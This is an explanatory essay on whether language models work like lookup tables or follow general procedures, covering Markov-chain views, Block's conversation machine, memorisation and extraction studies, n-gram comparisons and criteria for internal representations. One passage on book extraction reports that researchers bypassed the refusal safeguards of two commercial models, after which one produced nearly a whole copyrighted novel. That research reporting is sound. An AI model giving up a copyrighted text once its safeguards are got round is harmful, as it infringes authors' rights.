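A Markov chain moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) turns any language model into a Markov chain by treating the full contents of the context window as the state. With two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. The chain moves from 01 to 010 or 011. The window is full at 011, so the chain drops the oldest token and moves to 110 or 111. Each state has two possible successors, so the 14 × 14 table of transition probabilities has 28 nonzero entries and 168 zeros.

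Zekri and colleagues trained a small transformer of this size on a sequence of 40 digits, where each digit depended on whether the previous three had an even sum. They recorded the model's output for every possible input, and the resulting table fits on a page. It includes inputs that the model did not see in training. A sequence with such a rule repeats after at most four digits, so the training data contained at most four of the eight full windows. The table lists the model's probabilities for the others but does not show how the model arrived at them. In larger models, nearly all rows are for inputs absent from the training data. For GPT-3, Zekri and colleagues count about 10^9632 nonzero entries, against 500 billion tokens of training text.

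Most of those rows are for windows of gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) uses the same construction, with a special padding token to fill up short windows, and suggests counting only the windows that make sense. If the vocabulary has T tokens, and about b of them can sensibly follow any given token, where b is much smaller than T, there are roughly T × b^(K−1) such windows. This number still grows exponentially with K. A table with only these rows would also no longer have the model's extension, because the model gives a distribution after gibberish too.

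Zekri and colleagues also prove that if the chain runs long enough, the probability of finding it in each state settles to a value that doesn't depend on the prompt. How long this takes depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens the token probabilities when it is low and flattens them when it is high. Their small model took about 300 steps at the usual temperature and 30 at twice that, but a million steps were not enough at a fifth of the usual temperature. The proof needs every token to have a positive probability after every window. Rounding can break this condition, and so can always picking the most likely token, which may leave two prompts in two different loops. Many finite machines that take random steps eventually reach probabilities that don't depend on where they started, whatever procedure they follow, so this result does not help with step 6.

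The statistician Cosma Shalizi made the same identification a year earlier in the online notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), where he calls language models finite-order Markov models because they ignore everything beyond a fixed number of tokens. He illustrates this limitation with the "even process", which is related to the parity rule and writes either 0 or a pair of 1s after each coin flip. As with parity, it is enough to remember whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd, but this can't be determined from a window that contains only 1s. A window of 10 tokens contains only 1s one time in 32, and a window of 1,000 tokens does so about once in 10^150.

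Shalizi grants that a long window gives a very good approximation, but he thinks that larger models with more data will only add longer and longer contexts, "each as its own special rule", and can never switch to the simple description with two states. The context limit does not imply this, because a program could count back to the last 0 in its window and check whether the count is even. This single rule works for every window that contains a 0. A table that stores a separate answer for each window could produce exactly the same probabilities, and hence the same Markov chain, so we cannot tell from the chain which method a trained transformer uses.

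Shalizi calls language models Markov models without meaning to belittle them. People have built Markov models of language for a long time, and he knows of none whose results come close to those of current systems. A modeller who counts which token follows each long context soon meets contexts that never occurred in the data, and so has no counts to predict from. As Shalizi notes, the network must be doing some complicated smoothing across contexts. A defender of step 6 would have to explain why this smoothing counts as looking things up.

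### Block's conversation machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) describes the best-known lookup table in philosophy. Block imagines a judge who exchanges typed messages with a machine for an hour. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so a large team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one party's contributions are sensible. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that begin with A, B and C.

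This machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant play is no evidence that he is good at chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism.

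An obvious objection is that the list would be far too long for any physical machine. Block replies that he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. One logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition, however unlikely it is. *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines* (Shieber, 2014) examines whether the laws of nature permit such a machine.

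That reply is fair, but it also limits what we can conclude about language models from Block's machine. Block shows that a table could in principle hold an intelligent-looking conversation, not that anything that holds one is a table. He thinks a table could match people too. Human senses could work just as well if they distinguished only finitely many stimuli, so a person would face only finitely many possible sequences of stimuli in a given time, and programmers could list a response to each. Yet he thinks the evidence from psychology is overwhelming that people don't work like his machine. His argument therefore requires that two systems can give the same outputs for the same inputs but use different procedures. Someone who accepts it can't also infer from a language model's inputs and outputs alone that the model is a table.

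In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) treat the idea that language models are "Blockheads", as philosophers call Block's machine, as a null hypothesis, a default explanation that evidence might overturn. They think evidence has overturned it, although they allow that many of GPT-4's feats may come from something like memory retrieval.

### What the table would have to contain

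Block's short description makes his machine sound simpler than it is. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, works out what it would need. The judge can type anything, so the table must have a reply to every possible remark. McDermott estimates that there are 3.3 × 10^367 possible remarks at each turn, even if the judge has to keep to 500 characters and mostly use common words. The table must also store when each character of a reply appears, because Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

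Memory is even harder for a table to handle. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and later asks the machine what it is. The right answer has to be in a part of the table used only for conversations with Pradeep. Conversations with Fred and Michio need their own parts, which may be identical except for the name. A programmer would merge these parts by storing the name in a variable and inserting it where needed. McDermott forbids this because the argument is supposed to be about a trivial program, and a program with enough such devices is no longer trivial. A transformer can do what he forbids, since attention can carry information from the name's position to the answer's, using the same weights for every name.

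McDermott then asks who fills in the table. He first imagines an actor who pretends to be Aunt Bertha and answers the judge directly. Next, 10^367 actors each record a reply to one possible remark, and the judge hears only the reply to the remark he makes. The actors then record two turns ahead, then three, until they have recorded every possible conversation before the judge arrives. In the first case the judge is clearly talking to an actor, and McDermott sees no point at which recording further ahead changes that. So he rules out tables written by people, since they merely pass on their authors' intelligence.

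McDermott considers a table produced by automatically transforming a computer model of a person. He regards the table as an "optimized" version of the program and argues that anyone who attributes mental states to the program should attribute them to the table too. This is doubtful, because a reader who looks up 7 × 8 in a printed multiplication table does no multiplication, even though whoever computed the table did a lot. McDermott's question about where the rows come from still matters for language models, because the only general way to fill in a row of a large model's table is to run the model on that row's input. The table therefore can't replace an account of the procedure that produces its entries.

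### Swapping a model for a table

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel bases an argument on the table's equivalence to a language model in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025). He replaces the model in two steps. He first swaps it for a network with only one layer of units between input and output. By a well-known theorem, such a network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes if it is wide enough. He then swaps this network for a lookup table. The second step can be reversed by turning a table with n rows into a network of this kind with one unit per row. According to Hoel, narrower networks with the same outputs differ from the table only in how much they compress it.

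Hoel's conclusion about consciousness depends on the claim that language models are unusually close to lookup tables. He gives two reasons. First, a deployed model has fixed weights, whereas people keep learning. Second, known methods can replace a language model with a table, but it is unclear whether a human brain has a well-defined function from inputs to outputs.

Replacing a language model with a lookup table preserves its outputs, but so does replacing it with the shortest program that computes the same function. Hoel points out that every computable function has a shortest program, and that this program could take the table's place in his argument. He describes the two as opposite extremes, with no compression in the table and as much as possible in the program. If giving the same outputs were a reason to call the model a table, it would be an equally good reason to call it a short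 program.

In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, a June 2026 reply to Hoel, Costa accepts the swap for small functions such as single-digit multiplication, where a stored table and an arithmetic circuit both fit in a pocket calculator. But the table for Pythia-12B, an open language model of about 40 gigabytes, would not fit in the galaxy. Costa argues that an abstract table has no behaviour, because only a physical device can take in a question and return an answer. Hoel's argument requires the table's observed behaviour to match the model's, but nobody could ever observe the table.

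A commenter under the post, apparently Hoel, replies that his paper never requires anyone to be able to build the substitute. If physicists could define a machine that would refute general relativity, saying that the machine was too big to build would be a poor defence of the theory. The commenter adds that the table is only the simplest of a chain of equivalent systems, and that others, such as the network with one hidden layer, could also serve as the substitute.

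This answer is right about the purely mathematical claim that the table and the model have the same extension, where size is irrelevant. But Hoel also calls the chain of substitutions "literally constructible via known methods", which is true of Zekri and colleagues' 14-state model and false of Pythia. The comparison with relativity doesn't help with step 6 either. A law of physics covers every possible machine, but step 6 is about the machine that actually produces the text, and Costa is right that this machine can't contain the whole table. It could still contain a much smaller table of common passages and some way of handling everything else.

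### Why a shared extension is not enough

Steps 1 to 5 also apply to devices that nobody considers lookup tables. McDermott notes that any digital computer goes through only finitely many states in a fixed time. A laptop that runs for a year and receives a limited number of keystrokes therefore has the same extension as some table, whatever software is on it. So does a person with a limited lifespan, if Block is right about the senses. This holds even if the person learns, because a row of the table can cover a lifetime of inputs. The row for someone's ten-thousandth day would include everything that happened to them on the days before.

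If step 6 follows from step 5, then laptops and people are lookup tables too. A defender could accept this, but "table" would then mean only "finite device", and calling a language model a table would not distinguish it from a pocket calculator that adds by carrying digits. Alternatively, the defender could argue that some language models have stricter limits than laptops. A laptop can take a bigger disk without any change to its programs, but some transformers learn a separate vector for each position in the window, so they have none for position K + 1 and cannot process a longer text without modification. Other designs compute positions with a formula, so the same weights give an output for longer texts, though possibly a poor one. This difference in how strict the limits are doesn't show how a model processes texts inside the window.

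The more basic problem is that step 5 is about the extension and step 6 is about the procedure. *Representation in large language models* accordingly treats the claim that models only look things up as a claim about their algorithm. Differences in procedure become visible when something inside the system changes. If one row is wrong in a whole-input table for adding 10-digit numbers, one sum out of 10^20 comes out wrong. If the error is instead in the 200-row table for the school method, and the row for 7 and 5 with an incoming carry gives the digit to write as 4 instead of 3, about 4 percent of all sums come out wrong, all in the same way. The two adders had the same extension before the damage, so an observer who knew only their answers could not have predicted which errors would follow.

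### Finite devices and infinite functions

Opponents of the table view often say that a calculator computes addition, a function over all numbers, and stops at ten digits only because it runs out of room. They want to say the same of a language model that adds correctly. But the calculator's answers also fit many other functions, including one that matches addition up to ten digits and gives 5 for everything longer. Why say that the calculator computes addition and not this function?

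Saul Kripke raised this problem about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defines a function called "quus". If x and y are both smaller than 57, x quus y is x + y, and otherwise it is 5. Suppose someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic claims that this person has always meant quus by "plus", and so should have answered 5. The person's past answers can't settle the matter, because they all fit both functions. How the person is disposed to answer doesn't refute the sceptic either, since people make mistakes and can't deal with numbers too long to read in a lifetime.

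Kripke thinks a machine would not settle the matter either. A real machine is finite, and its parts can melt or slip. We can call an answer a malfunction only if we already know which function the machine is supposed to compute. Kripke says this depends on what its designer intended, which the sceptic can also question. The designer's intentions are even harder to appeal to with language models. The designers of a calculator intended it to add, but nobody wrote an addition procedure into a language model, and any ability it has to do sums comes from training on text.

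The best reply to the sceptic is to look at the mechanism. Nothing in the 200 rows of the school method depends on the length of the numbers. A device that switched to 5 at the eleventh digit would need an extra part to detect that digit, and an engineer can check whether there is one. If there is no such part, more memory of the same kind should be enough for the device to add 11-digit numbers. This prediction is not trivial, since it fails for a whole-input table, where more memory only adds blank rows.

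The sceptic can answer that "the same kind" again goes beyond the facts, because the circuit might follow the 200 rows for ten columns and some other rule after that. But this doubt applies equally to the table view. A machine that has found the right row in every test might be following a rule that returns 5 for every untested input. So the sceptic gives no reason to prefer "it looks up rows" to "it adds". Kripke would object that the simpler hypothesis may be the better one to believe even if no fact makes it true. That is a serious point about meaning, but to settle a dispute about how language models work, we only need to know which hypothesis to believe.

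Linguists make a similar idealisation when they say that people know a language with infinitely many sentences. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguishes competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge under limits of memory and attention. Most people understand "The rat the cat chased died" but get lost in "The rat the cat the dog bit chased died". With a pencil and some time, they can work out that the dog bit the cat. This suggests that they know the rule but ran out of memory while applying it.

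Block discusses this idealisation as an objection to his own argument. If we ignore boredom, death and limited memory, people can perhaps keep up a conversation of any length, and his machine can't. He readily accepts this, because stating the idealisation requires separating memory from the mechanisms that process language. That separation is already a claim about internal processing, which he thinks determines whether something is intelligent. He also warns that memory and language processing may be impossible to separate, in which case it makes no sense to talk about the same mechanism with more memory.

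His warning applies to transformers. A model might add in a single pass, moving the carry along by one column in each layer. To handle longer carries, it would need more layers, with weights that nobody has trained. A longer context window would not help, so "the same model with more memory" would not add all numbers. If the same model writes out the columns in a chain of thought, repeating the same step each time, it may need only more room to write. So it could be right to say that a model computes addition when it works step by step, but not when it answers at once.

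Sceptics about language models have reason to be wary of the word "competence", because people can use it to excuse any failure. Shalizi cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who reworded an exam question that ChatGPT had answered very well in early 2023. The new question was equivalent, but ChatGPT got it absurdly wrong. Nobody who had understood the first version would have been confused by the second, so a lack of memory is not a plausible explanation. Anyone who attributes a model's errors to performance rather than competence should therefore say which resource ran out, and predict that the errors will disappear when the model gets more of that resource with its weights unchanged.

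## The view that language models retrieve what they have seen

People who say that language models only repeat their training data mean that training stores pieces of text in the weights, and that the model finds pieces that fit the prompt and returns them, perhaps mixed or blurred. This is an empirical claim about the model's procedure, and it goes beyond saying that a table with the same outputs exists. It could be false of a system whose inputs and outputs could all be listed in a finite table, and it could be true of some sentences in a model's output but not others.

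### Versions of the claim

Cameron Yetman collects several versions of this view in *Representation in large language models*. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system that learns only from the form of text "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs" to respond coherently to new and changing inputs. No finite system can store that many. But a system needs a separate entry for each input only if it looks up whole inputs. The school method of addition, for example, gives infinitely many sums from a table of 200 rows. The argument therefore also depends on the premise that a system can't learn rules like the ones in that table from text alone, which is the point the two sides dispute.

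In 2021 Bender and three co-authors described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", guided by probabilities of how they combine. Yetman points out that this can mean two things. It may mean only that the model writes tokens according to how tokens combine in its training text, which describes the task but not the procedure. A model that had learned from a book of worked sums how to carry digits would also fit this description, because the digits it writes are the ones that usually come next in such books. It may instead mean that the model draws at random from a stored table of token sequences, which is a claim about the procedure and may be false.

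The linguist Vittoria Dentella and colleagues wrote in 2024 that language models "do not go beyond reproducing input patterns". How strict this claim is depends on what counts as a pattern. If carrying a digit is a pattern in the training text, a model that reproduces it can add numbers that never appear in that text.

In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang compared language models to a blurry JPEG of all the text on the web. JPEG is an image format that saves space by discarding fine detail, so the picture is only close to the original. In Chiang's view, a model rephrases its sources because it no longer has their exact words, and readers mistake the rephrasing for understanding. This version of the retrieval view explains how a model can write new sentences without working anything out. But models can reproduce many passages word for word, contrary to Chiang's claim that a search for an exact quotation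 will never succeed because the model does not store the exact words.

### Passages that models can recite

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how often models reproduce their training data word for word. Suppose the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". The number counts as extractable if the model, given "My phone number is", produces "555-6789" as its most likely continuation. The team gave a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checked whether it wrote the next 50 tokens exactly. They mainly used the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection.

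When model size increased tenfold, the share of passages that models recited exactly rose by 19 percentage points. Models were also more likely to recite a passage if it occurred more often in the training data or if the prompt was longer. The largest model completed 33 percent of the passages from a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 percent from a prompt of 450, so a model may have stored a passage that it fails to recite.

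To check whether larger models are simply better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models of similar size trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases, while the GPT-Neo model of the same size completed 40 percent. GPT-Neo must therefore have stored most of the passages it completed.

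These percentages come from a sample in which the team deliberately included many repeated passages. They estimate that the largest model had memorised at least 1 percent of the Pile as a whole. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training sequences.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They gave each system the opening words of a book and told it to continue exactly as in the original. If the reply was close enough, they kept asking for more. They measured how much of the book appeared in the output, counting only long stretches that matched almost word for word. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 percent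 of the book and Grok 3 produced 70.3 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the team bypassed their safeguards. Claude then produced nearly the whole book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter.

The team supplied only the book's opening, so the rest must have come from the weights. But they tried eleven copyrighted books, and most attempts recovered 10 percent or less. Famous books probably appear many times in the training data, in full and in quotations, which would fit the earlier finding about repetition. Outsiders can't check this, because the companies don't publish their training data.

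### Telling recall from good guessing

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports much higher figures for some books. The researchers trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 further on books by one author, then tested them on 81 other books. By their measure, the models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. Cooper (2026) disputes this measure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The researchers gave each model a plot summary of every few hundred words of a book, collected 100 outputs per summary, and counted every run of five or more words that matched the book anywhere. A book with 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book contains. In that much text, a phrase such as "two cups on the table" is likely to turn up even if the model never stored it. The summaries may also give away some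 of the wording, though the researchers discarded five-word runs that appeared in the prompt.

Cooper accepts another result of the study, that the models sometimes wrote hundreds of consecutive words from a book. Cooper has co-written extraction studies that use a stricter standard, usually 50 matching tokens, and so is not a neutral judge. The main objection still seems right. The study has no comparison with books the models can't have seen, so nobody can tell how much of the 85 to 90 percent is recall.

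Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn this comparison into a statistical test. They compare the probability a model gives a passage with the probabilities it gives similar passages written after its training, such as new Wikipedia entries. With 999 new passages and a tolerated error rate of 1 percent, the tested passage counts as memorised only if its probability is higher than the tenth highest among the new ones. If the new passages are comparable, a passage the model has not seen will pass by chance at most 1 percent of the time.

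When it had to produce ten tokens, the open model OLMo 2 32B completed 7.54 percent of Wikipedia passages from its training data and about 1.8 percent of new ones. So roughly a quarter of the apparent recall came from the text being predictable. Cooper and colleagues also tried an earlier method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence. It worked on Llama 2 13B for a famous saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and equally well for a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained.

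The test can also detect memorisation that never shows up in a model's output. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token passages from books, the threshold for passing was a probability between 10^-27 and 10^-21, depending on the book. A passage in which every token has probability 0.4 would pass, since 0.4^50 is about 10^-20, but the model would write it out in full only about once in 10^20 attempts. Unlike a lookup table, which either contains a row or doesn't, a model can store enough of a passage to make every word more likely without being able to recite it.

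All these experiments look for training text, and most use prompts designed to bring it out, so they can't show how models produce the rest of their output. A match also doesn't show that the model got the words from the matching document. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) present a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training data, but they warn against interpreting the matching documents as a cause of the output. A phrase like "on the other hand" occurs in many documents, and a writer could use it without having read any particular one of them.

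### How well n-gram rules predict a model's output

A better test for everyday text is to build a table from the training data and see how often it agrees with the model. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) does this with a more flexible window table. For each of the last seven tokens, a rule can require a match, ignore the token, or accept any token in its place. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what follows those three words in the training data, another counts what follows "the dog", and a third counts what follows "the", any single word, and then "dog".

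Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and tested it on 100 stories outside the training data. The best-fitting rule had the same most likely next token as the model in up to 79 percent of cases. After "Roxy loved to", for example, both predicted "play", although the story continued with "climb". For a larger model and text from Wikipedia, the figure was 68 percent.

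These figures overstate the table's performance, because Nguyen chose the best of several hundred rules for each token after seeing the model's prediction. A table used without the model needs a fixed way to choose a rule. A simple one is to use the longest run of final tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training data. This method agreed with the model in 56.7 percent of cases. Nguyen therefore says that the rules describe the predictions but do not explain them. Explaining them would require specifying in advance which rule applies, and that choice could take a lot of computation.

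Early in training, the model's predictions got closer to those of rules that use only a few tokens. Later they moved away from those rules but continued to get closer to rules that use six or seven tokens. We would expect this if Shalizi is right that more training only adds longer and longer contexts, each as a special case. But a model learning general procedures would also move away from the shortest rules, so the result doesn't favour either view.

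Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compares models with a table that covers the whole prefix. If a prefix occurs ten times in the training data and "the" follows it three times, the table gives "the" a probability of 0.3. These proportions also give the lowest possible error on the training data, so a model that could memorise everything would end up with them. Izzo tested the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and learned from the Pile, on about 84,000 strings from their training data. The measure was the share of probability that one would have to move between tokens to turn the model's distribution into the table's. For 20 percent of the strings, this share was below 0.6 percent, so the model and the table agreed almost perfectly. Some examples from the largest model show how much the fit varies:

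| Text so far | Occurrences in the training data | Share of probability to move |
|---|---|---|
| A question mark, then "A:" after a blank line | 5,885,514 | 0.00 |
| "@Expose private String" (from computer code) | 14,151 | 0.79 |
| "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" | 1 | 1.00 |

The last row is a problem for the view that models retrieve whole passages. The lookup table gives a probability of 1 to the only continuation in the data, while the model gives it almost none. The model's prediction is about as spread out as if 470 tokens were equally likely, which is more sensible, since almost anything could follow that phrase. Most of the training data is like this, because strings longer than about 20 tokens rarely occur more than once. For nearly all of these strings, a complete lookup table of the data would give a single continuation a probability of 1.

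In the row about computer code, the model had thousands of examples and still didn't match the proportions of their continuations. Izzo found the same for many common strings that can continue in many ways. A store of exact counts would match these proportions. Even where the model does match the table, it need not have stored the string. It can often predict the next token in a rare but regular string, such as a numbered list, because it has learned from other lists. However, these models are small by current standards, and larger ones memorise more. The comparison also doesn't cover text outside the training data, for which the table has no entry.

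*In-Context Language Learning* (2024) compares transformers with window tables whose counts come from the prompt instead of the training data. The transformers were given samples from artificial languages, each defined by a finite automaton. By the same measure of distance as Izzo's, the predictions of large transformers were 0.21 from those of a table that uses the last two tokens, and 0.36 from the correct probabilities. The models behaved much like n-gram tables here, but they had to work out the counts from the prompt, so this behaviour isn't enough to show that a model retrieves n-grams from its training data.

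### Approximate retrieval

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says that language models do approximate retrieval, meaning that they look for stored cases similar to the input. The AI researcher Walid Saba compares them to a fuzzy hash table. A hash table stores data so that a program can calculate from each input where to find its output. An ordinary hash table needs the exact input, but a fuzzy one sends inputs that share features to the same place, so it also has answers for new inputs.

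Yetman illustrates this with a program that translates English words into French by looking at pairs of neighbouring letters. The program has stored *chat* for "cat", with the pairs ca and at, and *chaton* for "kitten", with the pairs ki, it, tt, te and en. The word "kitty" is not stored, so an exact lookup table would have no answer for it. But "kitty" contains the pairs ki, it, tt and ty, and shares three of them with "kitten" and none with "cat", so the program answers *chaton*, a reasonable translation.

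Other new words show the limits of this method:

| New word | Pairs shared with "cat" | Pairs shared with "kitten" | Answer | Correct French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitty | 0 | 3 | *chaton* | *chaton* |
| mitten | 0 | 4 | *chaton* | *moufle* |
| cattle | 2 | 1 | *chat* | *bétail* |
| feline | 0 | 0 | none | *félin* |

The program assigns higher confidence to "mitten" than to "kitty" because it has no information about meaning. It can generalise to new words, but only where spelling is a good guide.

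Yetman replies that approximate retrieval is compatible with the view that language models use representations. He defines a representation as an internal state that carries information about some feature and helps cause behaviour that reliably depends on that feature. The buckets carry information about letter pairs, and the program uses them to sort new words, so they represent spelling. His reply to Chiang is similar. If a model compresses its training text into a form useful for predicting new text, compression may be how it acquires representations.

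This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that approximate retrieval needs no representations. But it doesn't settle whether language models memorise or compute, because a program can represent its inputs and still return only stored outputs. The French translator can't produce a word that is missing from its list, however well it sorts the English ones. So one can still make a weaker version of the table claim, that a model sorts inputs by their similarity to stored cases and builds its output from the stored outputs.

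The strength of this claim depends on what counts as a stored output and what counts as similar. If the stored outputs are single tokens, the claim is trivially true of every model that writes text, but if they are whole sentences, it is false of any model that writes a new one. Similarity is harder to define. Suppose someone says that a model answers 478 + 256 by retrieving the answer to a similar problem, 500 + 234, where two problems are similar if they have the same sum. To find the similar problem, the model would first have to add. Any computation can be described as retrieval in this way, by counting the computation as part of the search. The claim has content only if its defenders name a simple measure of similarity, such as shared tokens, before they see the results.

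### What would refute the view

In the strictest version of this view, a model can only return stored outputs for complete inputs. This version can't explain sensible responses to new prompts, and nearly every long prompt is new. Current chat systems also can't be only looking up the last seven tokens in a table, because they can usually recall a name the user mentioned several paragraphs earlier.

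Refuting approximate retrieval requires a task in which similar inputs often have different answers, such as parity. Suppose the training data contain a million random strings of 40 *a*'s and *b*'s, each labelled by whether its number of *b*'s is even or odd. There are about 1.1 trillion such strings, so another random string would almost certainly not be in the data. Changing a single letter always changes the answer, so a program that copies the answer of the stored string with the most letters in common would be right only a little more than half the time. A model that got 99 percent of new strings right could not be using that method.

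The kind of error a model makes is better evidence about the retrieval view than a poor score, which could also come from a learned procedure carried out badly. A model that retrieves similar cases should give wrong answers that are right for some nearby stored case, as the translator does when it answers *chaton* for "mitten". A model that carries digits but sometimes loses a carry should make errors in the column where the carry was lost, whether or not the training data contain a similar sum.

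One could also remove a case from the training data, retrain the model, and see whether its answer changes. If the answer depends on that case, the model probably memorised it. Carlini and colleagues note that such measures require training hundreds or thousands of models, which is impractical for large ones. The result can also mislead when the data contain many near-copies of the same case, because removing one may make no difference even if the model memorised the rest.

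A single clear success on a task like parity would refute the claim that language models never go beyond their stored cases, but not the claim that they retrieve most of what people ask them for. Yetman accepts that language models sometimes look up answers, and argues only that they don't always. To find out how often they look up answers, researchers would have to run such tests on the questions people actually ask, but most of those don't have a known set of similar cases in the training data.

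## The views that language models follow procedures, or do both

A model that always copies the nearest stored case will fail on tasks where similar inputs have different answers. Those who think language models follow procedures say that models succeed at some of these tasks because they reach answers by steps that also work on cases they have not stored. Hardly anyone claims that models only follow procedures, since models can recite whole chapters of famous books. Millière and Buckner, for instance, accept that models can repeat long stretches of their training data, but think they can also blend patterns from it into new outputs.

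### New combinations

In a 2009 book, the cognitive scientists Charles Gallistel and Adam King wrote that look-up tables "only give back what has been already put in". In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman uses this as a test. If a model gives correct answers for combinations it can't have stored, it must be doing something other than looking them up.

With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, one can form 100 million sentences like "Anna helps Boris". Someone who knows the 1,100 words and how word order works can tell who does what to whom in all of them, while a list would need a separate entry for each sentence.

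However, a lookup table can also produce new combinations. A window table with k = 1, built from text containing "Anna helps" and "helps Boris", can produce "Anna helps Boris" even if no training text contains that sentence. New outputs are therefore evidence against window tables only if they are correct and their correctness depends on something outside the window. They are evidence against approximate retrieval only if, in addition, the nearest stored case suggests the wrong answer.

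Yetman discusses a 2022 experiment on colours that comes closer to this. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples of colours from a limited part of the spectrum, each with a numerical code and a name, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers in 34 percent of cases. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that the codes had new names but the colours kept their positions relative to each other. The score was 36 percent, compared with 13 percent when they assigned names at random. Stored pairs of codes and names would not have helped after the rotation, but the model still needed to know from its training which colours are alike. The result therefore suggests that it applied something like a rule to stored knowledge. The model was wrong in most cases, although the scoring was strict and would have rejected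 "wine" for "dark red".

### Limited storage

Another argument is that a model with far fewer parameters than training tokens can't store all its training text, so it has to exploit regularities to predict that text well. According to Millière and Buckner, the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens, or about 29 tokens per parameter.

Suppose the text contains a million sums of two 10-digit numbers. Storing the answers one by one takes about 34 million bits. The school method uses a table of 200 rows, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry. Storing the table takes about 1,000 bits, plus the bits needed to apply it, and it also gives the answers to all other sums of that length. Training that rewards good prediction with little storage therefore favours generalisation, at least where a short rule exists.

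A large enough network can learn its training data even when the data has no regularities. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly labelled the photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. A standard network still learned the assigned labels for about 91 percent of its training pictures. It was wrong on 99.9 percent of new pictures, as expected, because the random labels had no pattern to learn.

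A shortage of space also doesn't guarantee that a model will find a procedure. A window table can exploit some regularities of English, such as "u" usually following "q". If long carries are rare in the training text, an approximation that ignores them will predict the text almost as well. Training may also miss a short rule that would have saved a lot of space. So the argument gives a reason to look for procedures where they would save a lot of space and where exact answers matter for predicting the text, but it doesn't prove that models contain them.

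### Internal states that represent something

Yetman's own case depends on what happens inside a model. Machine-learning researchers often call almost any state between input and output a representation, which makes it trivial that models have them. He proposes four stricter conditions, which he thinks are sufficient together but may not all be necessary. An internal state R of a system represents a feature z if:

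- R carries information about z.
- The system can exploit this information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z.
- R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Information here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about z. If a carry occurs half the time, the uncertainty about it is 1 bit. A state that always matches the carry has 1 bit of information about it, a state that matches it 90 percent of the time has about 0.53 bits, and an unrelated state has none.

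Yetman illustrates the other conditions with a map of Toronto. Someone who can use the map only to soak up spilled milk can't exploit its information about streets. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing factory, but it doesn't represent this for a driver whose behaviour has nothing to do with ink. Behaviour can be robust without being successful, so a driver who always holds the map upside down still has a map, even though they will reliably get lost.

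The carry in the school method meets all four conditions. It holds information about the columns to the right, and changing it changes the next digit in a predictable way. A whole-input table maps two numbers directly to their sum, with no separate state for the carry. If a language model has states like the carry, as researchers report for some trained models, it isn't just a whole-input table. But it may still lack a general procedure, like the French translator, which represents spelling but has no general procedure.

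Even a crude rule of thumb may meet the conditions. Yetman discusses BERT, an early transformer. Researchers tested whether it could tell if one sentence follows from another, and it often answered yes if all the words of the second sentence were in the first. This rule gives the right answer for "The doctor and the lawyer slept" and "The lawyer slept", but not for "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". BERT did well on common test sets but badly on one where the rule gives wrong answers. Yetman accepts that whether behaviour counts as robust depends on the task and environment. So someone who claims that a model represents something should also state the range of inputs the claim covers.

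### The driver with or without a map

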